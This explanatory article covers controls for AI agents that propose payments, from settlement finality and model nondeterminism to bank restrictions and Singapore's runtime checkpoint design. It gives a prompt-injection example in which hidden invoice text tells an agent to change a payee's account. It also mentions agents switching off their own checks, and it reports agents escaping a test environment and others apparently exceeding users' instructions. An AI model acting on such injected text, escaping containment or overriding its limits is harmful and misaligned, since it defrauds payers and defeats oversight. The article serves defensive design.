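# Tiered controls for AI agents that move money: fixed rules and advisory generative models

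## How a payment is authorised and settled, and where a generative model can enter

Tiered control lets AI agents work on payments without letting them decide whether money moves. A generative model, usually a large language model, produces text or structured data by sampling, so the same input can give different outputs. An AI agent is software in which such a model plans steps and calls tools, such as a payment interface, to reach a goal. Under tiered control, the model has an advisory role. It may read and explain documents and draft a payment, but it cannot authorise or execute the payment. Fixed rules, which are deterministic tests outside the model, determine whether the draft goes to the payment system, and a person approves the cases that the rules refer for approval.

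Payments are easy to correct at the start but hard, and sometimes impossible, to correct at the end, and the design takes this into account.

### One supplier payment, from invoice to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier 48,200 dollars for steel brackets. The invoice arrives by email. A clerk compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, then writes a payment instruction that lists the payer, the payee and their account number, the amount, the currency and the payment rail (the network that carries the payment, such as cards, instant transfers or wires). If the clerk mistypes the amount, anyone who notices at this stage can correct it without loss, because no money has moved.

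In the authorisation step that follows, someone with power over the account approves the instruction, and the bank checks that it came from the customer, that the account holds enough money and that the payee is not on a sanctions list. In clearing, the banks exchange the payment details and work out what one owes the other. In settlement, the payer's bank pays what it owes, often through accounts that both banks hold at a central bank.

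Settlement finality is the point after which a payment is legally complete and the payer cannot revoke it. That point depends on the payment rail. Fedwire, the US central bank's wire system, clears and settles each transfer individually, in a single step, on receipt. The Federal Reserve describes the settlement as "immediate, final and irrevocable". A treasurer who spots a wrong account number a minute later can ask for the money back but cannot revoke the transfer.

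Instant transfers leave about as little room. The federal rules for FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, are in *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022). A Reserve Bank has paid the receiving bank when it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. Once the supplier's bank accepts the order, it must credit the supplier immediately. Only the supplier's bank, not the manufacturer, may ask for more time, and only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the supplier is not entitled or permitted to receive the money.

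A Reserve Bank may route an order by the number that identifies the payee's bank, even if the order names a different bank, as long as it does not know of the mismatch. It has no duty to check for one, so a payment with a wrong digit can go through unless another party catches it. The sending bank has 60 calendar days to report an unauthorised or wrongly executed order to the Reserve Bank, but by then the payment has gone through and the issue is who bears the loss.

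When a supplier is paid by card, the card issuer approves the purchase within seconds, the supplier's bank submits it for clearing later, and the banks settle later still. The cardholder can still dispute the charge for weeks or months after settlement. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer recovers the money from the supplier's side through the network's chargeback procedure.

Software alone cannot make a payment final, because finality is a legal status. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund in April as the authors' own views, lists as a risk the use of distributed ledgers on which no statute recognises settlement as final. Users of such a ledger could face reversals, or losses in an insolvency, after the software has marked a payment complete.

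A generative model could take over the clerk's work in this example with modest consequences, because every later step can still catch its errors before the money moves. If the model had the approver's credentials, it could lose the full 48,200 dollars on a wire in one step.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities:

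pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and a 99.3% chance at 0.2. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Davidovic and Tourpe observe that financial applications typically run at very low temperatures for this reason.

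Generative models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance altogether. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which its engineers sent a model with 235 billion parameters the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

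The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds, so one customer's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything afterwards builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, finds that the number and version of the graphics processors also contribute, and that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, since an early change affects more of the text that follows.

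Engineers can fix this particular fault. When Thinking Machines replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix makes the model slower. On a separate workload with a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary one. A bank that rents a model from a provider can't make that change itself, and it may not be able to control the temperature setting either. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and the other sampling settings.

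A model's wording can vary without changing its decision, so it matters which of the two varies. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave the same output every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters was only 12.5% consistent (confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). They conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but one very large model and 16 runs are limited evidence for that. Their main measure also counts a single changed character as a difference, which is stricter than a payment needs. Their separate measure of factual drift is too lenient for payments, because its 5% tolerance for numbers treats 48,200 and 50,600 as the same amount.

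*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested the consistency of agents' decisions rather than their wording. Agents repeatedly chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate each of 50 invented compliance alerts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the recorded decision was the same in all eight runs on every alert. For Gemini Flash, also at temperature zero, it was the same across three runs on only 68% of alerts. Claude Sonnet 4, at its provider's default settings, reached 82%. These are older models, and the figures don't rank them, because more runs give more chances to disagree. A system that picks one label nine times in ten will pick it every time in 73% of three-run tests but only about 43% of eight-run tests. The test software also recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a decision in the output, so some of the agreement may be an artefact.

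In the companion task, on faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled a trade with a negative price "quarantine" in all three runs, but it called the tool that escalates to a person only in the first. An audit of the labels alone would have missed this difference. It matters because an agent acts through its tool calls, and in a payment system one of those calls could send money.

Even if a bank's model always returned identical output for identical input, it would still not be rule-bound. A rule that blocks any amount above 50,000 dollars depends on one field, and an auditor can read it and know how it will treat a new invoice. A model's output depends on every token in its input, so a new date format or an extra line in the footer might change it, and there is no written rule to consult. Davidovic and Tourpe make much the same point, dividing the concern into the lack of guaranteed reproducibility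 and the lack of legal interpretability for an individual transaction. Lowering the temperature helps somewhat with the first but not with the second.

### Tool calls and prompt injection

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent through tool calls. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and conventional software runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. For the bracket invoice, an agent might call one tool to fetch the purchase order, another to look up the supplier and a third to submit a proposal, which is a structured request stating the payer, payee, amount, currency, rail and purpose. Conventional code always runs between the model's request and the tool's execution, and an institution can put a control there.

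A developer using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, can forbid tool calls and can require that any call fit a fixed format, but cannot force the model to make one. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that settings that force a tool call now return an error, and it advises developers to say in the prompt when the tool applies. If a bank's sanctions check runs only when the agent calls it, the check will run most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to. The surrounding code therefore has to run the check regardless of what the model does. Requiring a fixed format doesn't prevent a fraudulent payment either, because a fraudster's account number fits the field as well as the supplier's.

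Prompt injection is text in the material the model reads, such as an invoice, that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the operator's instructions and the supplier's document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably separate them. The bracket invoice might include a line in white type on a white background, which the clerk would not see, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the account number before paying. Invoice fraud aimed at people is far older, but it has to persuade someone, who may find the request odd and call to check. Davidovic and Tourpe cover the subject in one sentence, warning of significant risk if attackers gain control of agents that can trigger financial operations by themselves.

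### Rules, scores and agents since the 1980s

Payment firms have used AI for more than forty years, but for most of that time people still initiated the payments. In Davidovic and Tourpe's history, American Express's Authorizer's Assistant of the 1980s encoded the judgement of credit staff as if–then rules, and systems of this kind fell behind because fraudsters changed their methods faster than anyone could update the rules. In the 1990s, neural networks such as Falcon Fraud Manager began to score transactions by their probability of fraud. Analysis of networks of accounts and devices followed in the 2000s, and deep learning and biometric checks in the 2010s. In the 2020s, AI has begun to help initiate payments, through voice payments on India's Unified Payments Interface and through Visa and Mastercard pilots in which agents assemble purchases under preset limits. The current design again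 uses if–then rules to authorise payments, for reasons of accountability, although rules are no better at spotting new fraud than they were in the 1980s.

### Three layers and four tiers

Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment into three layers to work out where a model belongs. In the first, intent and orchestration, agents search, compare, negotiate and plan to turn a person's goal into a structured request. The second, control and authorisation, tests that request against the account holder's mandate (a recorded, limited permission), the institution's policies and the regulatory checks. If the request passes, it becomes an authorised instruction; otherwise it stops there or goes back to the agent for revision. The third layer, settlement, executes the instruction without changing it.

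The paper confines probabilistic reasoning to the first layer to prevent an adaptive system from making irreversible payments without checks or accountability. It does not object to probability in payments generally, since fraud scoring has used it for decades. Most payment regimes also require that an order be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. If a model authorised payments by sampling its output, rerunning it might not reproduce a disputed decision. In the first layer, the same inconsistency leads only to a rejected request. The paper acknowledges that agents could do some work at settlement, such as automated reconciliation, but chooses to exclude them, giving up some efficiency for legal certainty.

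The framework is a design recommendation, not a description of every existing system. The paper describes the second layer as strictly rules-based but places machine-learning fraud systems in it, and one passage refers to the adaptive logic of the first two layers. The paper addresses this by allowing such models to inform authorisation but not perform it. That distinction is workable, but it is hard to maintain when a bank refuses every payment with a fraud score above 0.9. The threshold is a fixed rule, but the score comes from a model that can be wrong in either direction. It seems clearer to treat model-based checks as a separate tier.

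A deterministic second layer does not make the whole system deterministic. It always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, but the agent may turn the same invoice into different proposals on different days, and those can receive different verdicts. Sending rejected proposals back for revision also gives the agent more chances to produce a wrong proposal that satisfies the rules. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in twenty attempts would be about 33%.

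Davidovic and Tourpe use "deterministic" to describe how a system executes its rules, not how people chose them. Spending thresholds and sanctions lists still reflect human judgement and policy. A deterministic rule gives reproducible results, but they may not be correct. If an employee enters the wrong account number for the bracket supplier in the list of approved payees, the rule will approve that account every time, and the audit trail will show nothing wrong. Likewise, the small model's consistency over 50 compliance alerts is not evidence that it judged them well.

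Four tiers of control follow from this. The advisory model works in the first of the three layers and the other tiers in the second; none of them operates at settlement, where it would be too late. Each has a particular failure to contain:

- The advisory model, which has no power to authorise or execute, keeps a misread invoice or a prompt injection from becoming anything worse than a bad proposal.
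- Fixed rules stop payments that break a limit someone could write down beforehand, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved payees.
- Model-based checks look for payments that break no written rule and still resemble fraud or error.
- The human approver handles proposals that the rules escalate, meaning that they pause until a person approves or rejects them, because the stakes or the doubts are too great for software to settle.

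## Deciding what an AI agent may see, propose or carry out

Building tiered control starts with listing every action the agent could take and deciding how far it may go with each. An instruction such as "help with supplier payments" is too vague to build from. For the bracket invoice, it could mean opening the PDF, drafting the transfer or changing the supplier's account number, which carry very different risks.

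Six levels of authority are enough for most systems:

- Read: the agent can retrieve information but cannot change it.
- Explain: it can put what it retrieved into words, for instance why an invoice doesn't match the purchase order.
- Recommend: it can suggest a course of action, such as paying early to get a discount.
- Prepare: it can fill in a proposal, which then waits for a person.
- Execute within limits: its proposal can take effect without a person looking at it, provided it passes the fixed rules.
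- Never: the agent has no tool for the action.

"Execute within limits" can describe two very different systems. In one, the agent submits a proposal and fixed rules outside the model release the payment, so the model still has only an advisory role. In the other, the agent holds the bank password and its prompt tells it to stay under 500 dollars. Because that limit is only text in the prompt, a prompt injection can lead the model to ignore it. The word "limit" should therefore refer only to limits that code outside the model enforces. Similarly, "never" should mean that the agent has no tool for the action, since an agent that is only instructed not to send wires might still send one.

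### What raises or lowers the level

In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) tells banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. In payments, the consequences of an error depend on a few facts about the transaction.

One consideration is whether anyone can reverse a payment, which mostly depends on the payment rail. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," says Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of the financial-planning company Wealth.com, in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

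The amount matters both per payment and in total. An agent limited to 500 dollars per payment can still send 100 payments of 490 dollars, which together exceed the bracket invoice. Whether the payee is known also matters. If the manufacturer overpays a supplier it has used for years, the supplier will probably credit the next invoice, whereas a fraudster will keep the money.

The last criterion is who bears the loss. US law limits consumers' losses on electronic transfers they did not authorise, but the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, says this protection may not apply when agents are involved. It is safer for a bank to allow an agent less when the customer carries the risk, because a bank that doesn't pay for mistakes has less reason to set tight limits.

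A bank applying these criteria to a business customer like the manufacturer might make the assignment below. An in-house agent is one that the financial institution runs itself. An outside agent is one that a customer or another company runs and requests access to accounts.

| Action | If it goes wrong | In-house agent | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance or list of transactions | No money moves, but data can leak | Read | Read, through a connector |
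| Explain why an invoice and an order differ | Someone may act on a wrong explanation | Explain | Explain |
| Suggest a payment date or a cheaper rail | A late fee or a lost discount | Recommend | Recommend |
| Move cash between the customer's own accounts at the bank | Easy to reverse, though an overdraft is possible | Execute within limits | Prepare |
| Pay a small regular bill to an approved payee | Small loss, usually recoverable | Execute within limits | Prepare |
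| Pay a 48,200-dollar invoice to an approved supplier by instant transfer | Recovery depends on the supplier's goodwill | Prepare | Prepare |
| Add a payee or change an account number | Every later payment to that payee may go to a thief | Recommend | Never |
| Send a wire to a payee for the first time | Possible loss of the full amount | Prepare | Never |
| Raise the agent's own limits | The other controls stop working | Never | Never |

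The outside agent gets less authority in several rows because the bank can't inspect its model, its prompt or the documents it reads.

The approved-payee rule works only if the list of payees is accurate, so adding a payee needs strict control even though it moves no money and would rank low by amount. If a supplier seems to have changed banks, the agent should only point this out. An employee should enter the new account number after confirming it through contact details the agent didn't supply, such as the phone number on an old contract.

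Reading also carries risk. An agent that reads email from strangers and can also send email can leak the company's balances, even though neither permission looks dangerous by itself. The designer therefore has to check combinations of permissions as well as each one individually.

### The line that four US institutions drew in October 2026

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for consumers. Hong's (2026) *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* reports that Muse can connect to a user's accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps with the customer's permission, and give guidance on balances, transactions and investments. Some bank customers went further and gave outside agents their passwords, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

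*Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said within one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money, though authorised connectors could still read balances. This summary is broadly accurate, but the four companies' positions are not identical.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on October 13 that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because the risk to clients and the bank was too high. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the bank blocks any agent it detects trying to get in with a customer's credentials. The bank does support data sharing through open-banking providers such as Plaid. According to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026), its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum,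 said on the same call that JPMorgan was working on a suitable way to connect agents. JPMorgan is therefore refusing the current method of access, possibly only temporarily.

Citigroup took the firmest position. It said it does not let outside agents log into a customer's account or transact directly on its digital platforms, but does allow limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers.

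Bank of America came closer to setting a condition. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, spoke to CNBC on October 14, and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that the bank is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, and that it believes a person should approve money leaving an account. The bank is also working with agent providers so that customers don't lose track of money an agent has moved. An outside agent could in principle meet these terms.

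Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts, "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients." Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, explains that Wurster objects to agents using a customer's credentials to work inside Schwab's systems without its controls, not to AI itself.

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. Two industry leaders quoted in June in Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) had already warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

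A password grants all six levels at once, including the ones that should be "never", while a connector lets the bank grant them one at a time. Schwab is building its connector on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK notes that the read-only restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies, not from MCP, and another firm could use the same protocol to let an agent send wires.

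The evidence that outside agents have already done harm is thin. On October 22 Axios reported that some had appeared to act beyond their users' instructions and had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concludes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

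Wurster said that Schwab blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. That is a tiny number for a firm holding 13.3 trillion dollars of client assets, and Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that he takes it as a sign that people aren't yet ready to trust AI with their full accounts. But Schwab can only count the agents it detects, and an agent with a working password is hard to detect, so the count doesn't settle whether he is right.

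### Changes since the announcements

JPMorgan and Citigroup now have terms that let them treat an AI agent's actions as the customer's own, even if the agent misunderstood its instructions. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives October 27 as the date JPMorgan's terms took effect, whereas the National Law Review gives January 1, 2027. Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright, but its terms effective November 24 put the risk on the customer. Citizens and PNC have made changes similar to Citigroup's, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

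Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (2026) describes a new pilot in which a select group of clients connect Anthropic's Claude to their accounts. Claude can read positions and research and, for clients set up on Schwab's thinkorswim trading platform, can "prepare, place, and manage trades" with the client in the loop. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Claude still can't move client funds and that Schwab keeps control of authentication.

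So Claude can help a client buy a risky option but can't send 50 dollars to that client's bank. The reason is probably theft. The proceeds of a trade stay in the client's account, so a thief who hijacks the agent usually gains little from trading, whereas a transfer can send the money directly to the thief. Reversibility doesn't explain the difference, since a completed trade can lose a great deal and the client usually can't undo it. The German bank Scalable Capital set the same limits in August. Hong reports that the bank's customers can place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok and must approve each one, and that the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals.

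Schwab offers a separate connection for independent advisers who keep client accounts there. They can now use Claude to draw on clients' accounts, positions and history for research and preparation, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Advisor Services Expands AI Inside Schwab Advisor Center*.

Unlike the largest banks, some smaller ones are letting agents access accounts, Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. What a customer's agent may do now depends partly on which bank the customer uses.

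### What institutions let their own agents do

Schwab's assistant, Charley, is live. Schwab announced it on September 30 for a phased rollout from October, and Wurster's *CEO's Note* (2026) of November 13 lists it among the year's launches. Charley answers questions about balances, transactions and tax documents. Charles Schwab's *Meet Charley, Schwab's New AI-Powered Assistant* (2026) lists actions it can complete, including updating watchlists, enrolling securities in dividend reinvestment, adding beneficiaries and changing contact details. The list does not include making transfers or payments, but Charley offers information and next steps on both.

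Two of those actions are riskier than they sound. A beneficiary may inherit the account, and someone who changes the contact details may receive the security alerts meant for the client. A bank that sorted actions by whether they move money would class both as routine. Exame reports that Schwab warns clients that Charley's results may be inaccurate and advises them to check that it made the changes correctly. That advice is sensible, but it makes the client responsible for the final check.

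JPMorgan's Smart Cash is still in development. PYMNTS describes it as a sweep, a service that automatically moves idle cash to where it earns more. A fixed rule such as "move anything above 5,000 dollars into savings each Friday" would be enough to run a sweep, and it would be easier to audit than a generative model.

In Singapore, DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning work around agents in wealth advice, client onboarding, identity checks, compliance and operations, according to The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?*. The article does not describe any agent that sends payments. Bryan Keasberry of the compliance-software company Fenergo says in the article that many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments. He thinks it is harder to build AI into regulated work where its output affects a customer's risk rating or the advice they get.

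Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has published a design that would allow agents to do more. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the bank's July white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, gives each action an agent proposes one of four outcomes: it executes automatically, proceeds with a flag for later review, pauses for a person or is refused. The paper isn't binding. JPMorgan keeps outside agents away from customers' money, but it was one of the eight companies that helped develop the paper.

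Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched agentOS in May as a single environment for running agents across core banking, payments and customer servicing. Six banks helped build it, and PYMNTS reported in August that two institutions were running it in beta. It includes human approval steps, audit trails and a switch to shut agents off. Those features make supervised payments possible, but a beta at two institutions is weak evidence that agents can make payments safely.

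Banks have also become warier of their own agents since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes*, citing Reuters, says that several US banks now treat in-house agents somewhat like employees, giving them their own credentials and defined permissions. The banks keep passwords, activity logs and critical security controls separate from the agents, limit how long an agent can run and add emergency shut-offs.

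### Protecting customers or protecting deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from deposits. In September Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned of an "agentic bank run", in which assistants continually move household cash to wherever it earns most. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while the alternatives he cited pay between 3.3% and 5%. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. That is closer to a worst case than a forecast, since much of this money would probably stay where it is, but even a fraction of that cost would give the banks a strong motive to keep agents out.

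Lohrfink makes the same point from outside the banks. He says most people would tell an agent to find the best rate if it were that easy, and that the difficulty of moving money now keeps it in cash that banks can lend out at higher rates. JPMorgan's work on its own sweep gives critics another argument, because a bank that controls the only automatic sweep can choose where the money goes.

The banks reply that their concern is security, and some deny that the threat to deposits is serious. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called it "completely overdone", since anyone who wants a higher rate can already move their money online. This misses Sløk's point that many people never get round to it, and that an agent would do it for them. Better support for the banks is that companies with no deposits to protect have also shut agents out. The National Law Review mentions Amazon, Delta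 and Yelp, though they may have commercial reasons of their own. It also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

The security argument is convincing on passwords. It's much weaker against a transfer that an outside agent prepares and the customer confirms in the bank's own app, where the bank controls the login and can show the customer the payee and the amount. Schwab's pilot already involves the client in trades. If banks eventually have a safe connection for agents but still limit outside agents to reading while the banks' own sweeps move cash, it will be hard to attribute that limit to security.

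Even an agent's right to read account data is unsettled in the US. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's open-banking rule of October 2024 would have required banks to share this data with third parties authorised by customers, and barred banks from charging for it. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the Bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including the ban on fees. Banks may end up charging outside agents for the access they now allow.

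### Advice only, or execution within limits

Most people in this debate agree about the two ends of the action table. Agents may read balances, and nobody quoted here wants one sending wires to strangers unsupervised. They disagree about the middle rows, such as small regular bills. In both designs, fixed rules authorise the payment and the model stays advisory, but the two sides dispute whether a person must also approve each payment.

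Lohrfink thinks AI should inform financial decisions but not execute them "fully unsupervised". One reason for supervision is that fixed rules can miss problems a person might catch. Suppose an approved supplier sends a 180-dollar invoice, which is under the payment limit, for brackets it never delivered. A rule that checks only the payee and the amount will let the payment through, but a clerk might remember that no delivery came. According to La Opinión, Naresh Raheja, a specialist in AI risk management, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that did not show up in tests. PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

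The case for limited execution starts from the fact that money already moves without anyone approving each payment. Direct debits, standing orders and sweeps do it every day. Reviewing everything also costs money. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p on a payment of amount A, and the payer recovers a share r of the loss, the expected loss is

p × A × (1 − r)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the payer recovers nothing. The expected loss is $48.20 on a $48,200 invoice and six cents on a $60 phone bill. If a review costs $5 of a clerk's time and catches every error, it is well worth doing for the invoice but not for the phone bill. PYMNTS reports that the volume of decisions agents can generate is starting to exceed what compliance teams can review by hand. An approver facing hundreds of phone bills may also stop reading them closely.

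This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single prompt injection in a supplier's invoice template could affect every invoice from that supplier on the same day. An average is a poor measure of the bank's exposure on such a day, so the worst case is a better guide than the expected loss. Suppose an agent can pay only approved payees, at most 200 dollars at a time and at most ten times a day, and can't change the payee list or its own limits. However badly the model performs, the agent can lose at most 2,000 dollars a day, and only to businesses the customer already deals with. A company can decide whether to accept that maximum loss without estimating how reliable the model is.

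A wire to a new payee could lose the whole balance, however reliable the model has been. It seems reasonable to start every payment at "prepare" and move an action up to "execute within limits" only when the institution can state the largest possible loss and whoever would bear it has accepted that figure. By that test, many small bills would qualify fairly soon, but first-time wires probably never would.

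## Placing a checkpoint between the agent's proposal and the payment system

A cap of 2,000 dollars a day on an agent's losses holds only if code outside the model enforces it on every payment. That code runs in a checkpoint that every proposal must pass before it reaches the payment system. Singapore has gone further than most countries in describing one. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) on July 3, 2026, sets out what such a checkpoint should contain. "Runtime" means the moment an agent tries to act.

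Banks already test models before they deploy them and audit transactions afterwards. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) explains that the white paper addresses the period in between, when an agent is about to act and nobody checks. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that monitors APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), so he has a commercial interest, but he quotes the white paper closely.

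### From proposal to payment

The design separates three jobs. The agent proposes, the checkpoint gives a verdict and a payment service executes. The 48,200-dollar bracket invoice would go through these steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal to pay the supplier by instant transfer, with the invoice number and a reason.
2. The checkpoint verifies which agent sent the proposal and refuses it if that agent isn't registered.
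3. It retrieves the controls that apply to this agent, this customer and this kind of payment.
4. It looks up the facts that the controls depend on, such as the supplier's account number, and applies the controls to reach a verdict.
5. It records the proposal, the controls and the verdict.
6. If the verdict allows the payment, the checkpoint sends a permit to the payment service, which alone holds the credentials for the payment system. An invoice this large needs a person's approval, so the checkpoint sends no permit until someone gives it.

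The checkpoint treats the agent's output only as a request, because nothing about how the agent produces it guarantees that it is correct or authorised. *Faramesh* (2026) gives this reason in proposing a similar control layer for agents in general. *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure*, a paper from the vendor 11/11 AI, describes a layer that applies to an agent's conduct whatever model the agent uses. With such a layer, a bank can replace its model without rewriting its payment rules.

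The checkpoint must run somewhere the agent can't alter. If both run in one program, an agent that can execute code or edit files might change a limit or switch off a check. For this reason, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, puts enforcement outside the agent's execution environment. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, goes further and runs each agent session in its own isolated process, so an attacker who takes over one session can't read another's memory or files.

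### The components of SAFR

In SAFR, the proposal is a "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes it as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. According to Boksic, one field gives the type, scope and parameters of the action. Another, the action trace, lists the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. For the bracket invoice, the trace might show that the agent opened the PDF, fetched the purchase order and compared the two totals.

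Four components process the envelope:

- Agent identity ties the proposed action to a registered agent, before any other evaluation.
- The controls repository is the institution's rulebook. It holds controls that come from the law, the institution's own policies, product rules and customers' mandates.
- The disposition engine tests the action against the relevant controls and settles on an outcome.
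- The audit log is an append-only record of every decision, which means that the software can add entries but not edit or delete them.

SAFR calls the engine's four outcomes "deny", "escalate", "auto-execute" and "observe". "Observe" lets an action through but flags it for later review. This offers no protection for an instant transfer, because the payment is final before anyone reads the flag. "Observe" suits actions that the institution can undo, such as moving cash between a customer's own accounts.

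Boksic lists five factors that calibrate the outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of impact on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. An institution still has to turn them into rules with specific numbers. Novelty is the hardest, because the institution needs a record of an agent's normal behaviour before it can call anything abnormal.

A SAFR verdict can draw on probabilistic controls as well as fixed rules. The repository's generic controls, such as exposure limits, are deterministic, while its AI-specific controls, such as tests of evidence quality, are often probabilistic. A bank that wants fixed rules to decide whether money moves can restrict the probabilistic controls to denying or escalating payments. Those controls could then delay a legitimate payment but could never release one that the rules would have stopped.

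The log needs protection from the people who run it as well as from the agent. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, recommends a hash chain as a simple way to expose tampering. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text changes. Each entry's fingerprint covers the new record r and the previous fingerprint:

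hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone changes 48,200 to 4,820 in the tenth entry, the tenth fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. But an administrator who controls the whole log could change the entry and recompute those fingerprints, so someone outside that administrator's control should keep a copy of the latest one. The post's claim that the method needs no trusted third party is therefore only partly true. A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. Whether such records settle a dispute with a customer is a separate legal matter.

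### The treasury use case and SAFR's legal status

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, where agents carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates. Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and its private bank, and Manulife as the sources of the white paper's examples across all uses. All of them helped write the framework or belong to a group that did. Their examples show that the framework can describe real work but are weak evidence that it stops bad payments.

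On November 19, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a more open trial, a sandbox (a supervised environment for experiments) that will cover corporate treasury and payment services. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that in the treasury case, an agent could monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments, decide when and where to move funds, and move them using tokenised deposits (bank deposits represented as digital tokens). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and the terms on which it accepts each instruction. Every proposal would therefore have to satisfy both sets of limits. If the company allowed transfers of up to 100,000 dollars and its bank only 50,000, the lower limit would apply.

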